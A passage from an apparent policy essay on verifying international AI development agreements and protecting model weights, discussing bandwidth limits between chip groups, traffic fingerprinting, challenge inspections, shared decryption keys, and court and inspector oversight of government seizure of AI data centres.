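Inspectors could also learn a good deal without seeing the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes dividing the AI chips into groups of, say, 128 and allowing only a very slow connection between groups. Training across groups would then be extremely slow, but each group could still answer users' questions. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ordinary training needs about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, while reading users' questions needs about 85 kilobytes per second. The proposed limit is 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, which takes into account training methods that need less communication.

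Cameras and occasional visits could confirm that the slow connections were still in place. But loading the Llama model through one of these connections would take about 75 days, so the equipment would need a faster setting for occasional use. A state could also quickly remove the speed limit if it left the agreement.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record the traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, so that inspectors could later check how the chips had been used. It would suit an SL5 site, which should have very few outside connections. The design is still only schematic, and the countries involved would have to agree on who could read the recordings.

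None of this rules out a secret site elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious places to find one, but warns that these may miss well-hidden sites or training spread over many small ones. The draft treaty therefore includes challenge inspections, which a council would have to approve. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and its proactive decisions would require consensus. If that rule applied to challenge inspections, either country could block an inspection of its own base.

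### Could safeguards restrain the guards?

Shared keys would prevent any one party from decrypting the weights alone. Suppose a developer, a ministry and an independent body each hold part of the key, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing to misuse the weights. If any two parts are enough to decrypt them, the chance of misuse is 2.8%. If all three are needed, it is 0.1%. But if each keyholder is unavailable 5% of the time, requiring all three parts would block legitimate work 14% of the time, compared with 0.7% if two are enough.

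These figures assume that the keyholders decide independently, which the Anthropic dispute makes doubtful. A ministry that can threaten to blacklist the developer may get it to agree, and their two key parts would then be enough. It would be safer to require all three parts for copying the weights or changing their permitted uses, and to choose a third keyholder that the government can't easily pressure. Shared keys also can't stop guards from cutting off the power or locking out the staff.

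Civilian oversight by courts and legislatures can address those abuses, but it takes time. Several agencies stopped using Claude within days of Trump's order, while Lin's final ruling took six months. Interim rulings came sooner and, MeriTalk reports, left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies while the cases continued. In April the appeals court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A government would also be most likely to commandeer a data centre during such a conflict.

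Because a court can't recall copied weights the way it can restore a contract, the law and the site's agreement should require a judge's approval before state guards enter the machine hall against the developer's wishes, with a narrow exception for emergencies such as a fire or an attack. Legal conditions also need someone to enforce them. One of the laws used against Anthropic required Hegseth to determine first that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the government's record about which alternatives it had considered, and its letters to Congress didn't describe any.

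Independent inspectors could find abuses that courts never hear about. Government inspectors general exposed the failures at Y-12 and in Teixeira's unit in detail, but only after the damage was done. They also belong to the executive branch, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. Inspectors at a state-guarded AI site would need the right to arrive unannounced and read the access logs, and a secure way to report to the legislature. It should also be hard for the government they inspect to dismiss them.

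Belfield suggests sharing control more widely by having a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies carry out the largest training runs. He argues that such a partnership could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one company or state. The partners could watch one another, and each could hold part of the key. But the building would still be in one country, whose soldiers could take it over. To guard against that, the other partners would need encrypted copies of the weights at home and enough computing power to run them.
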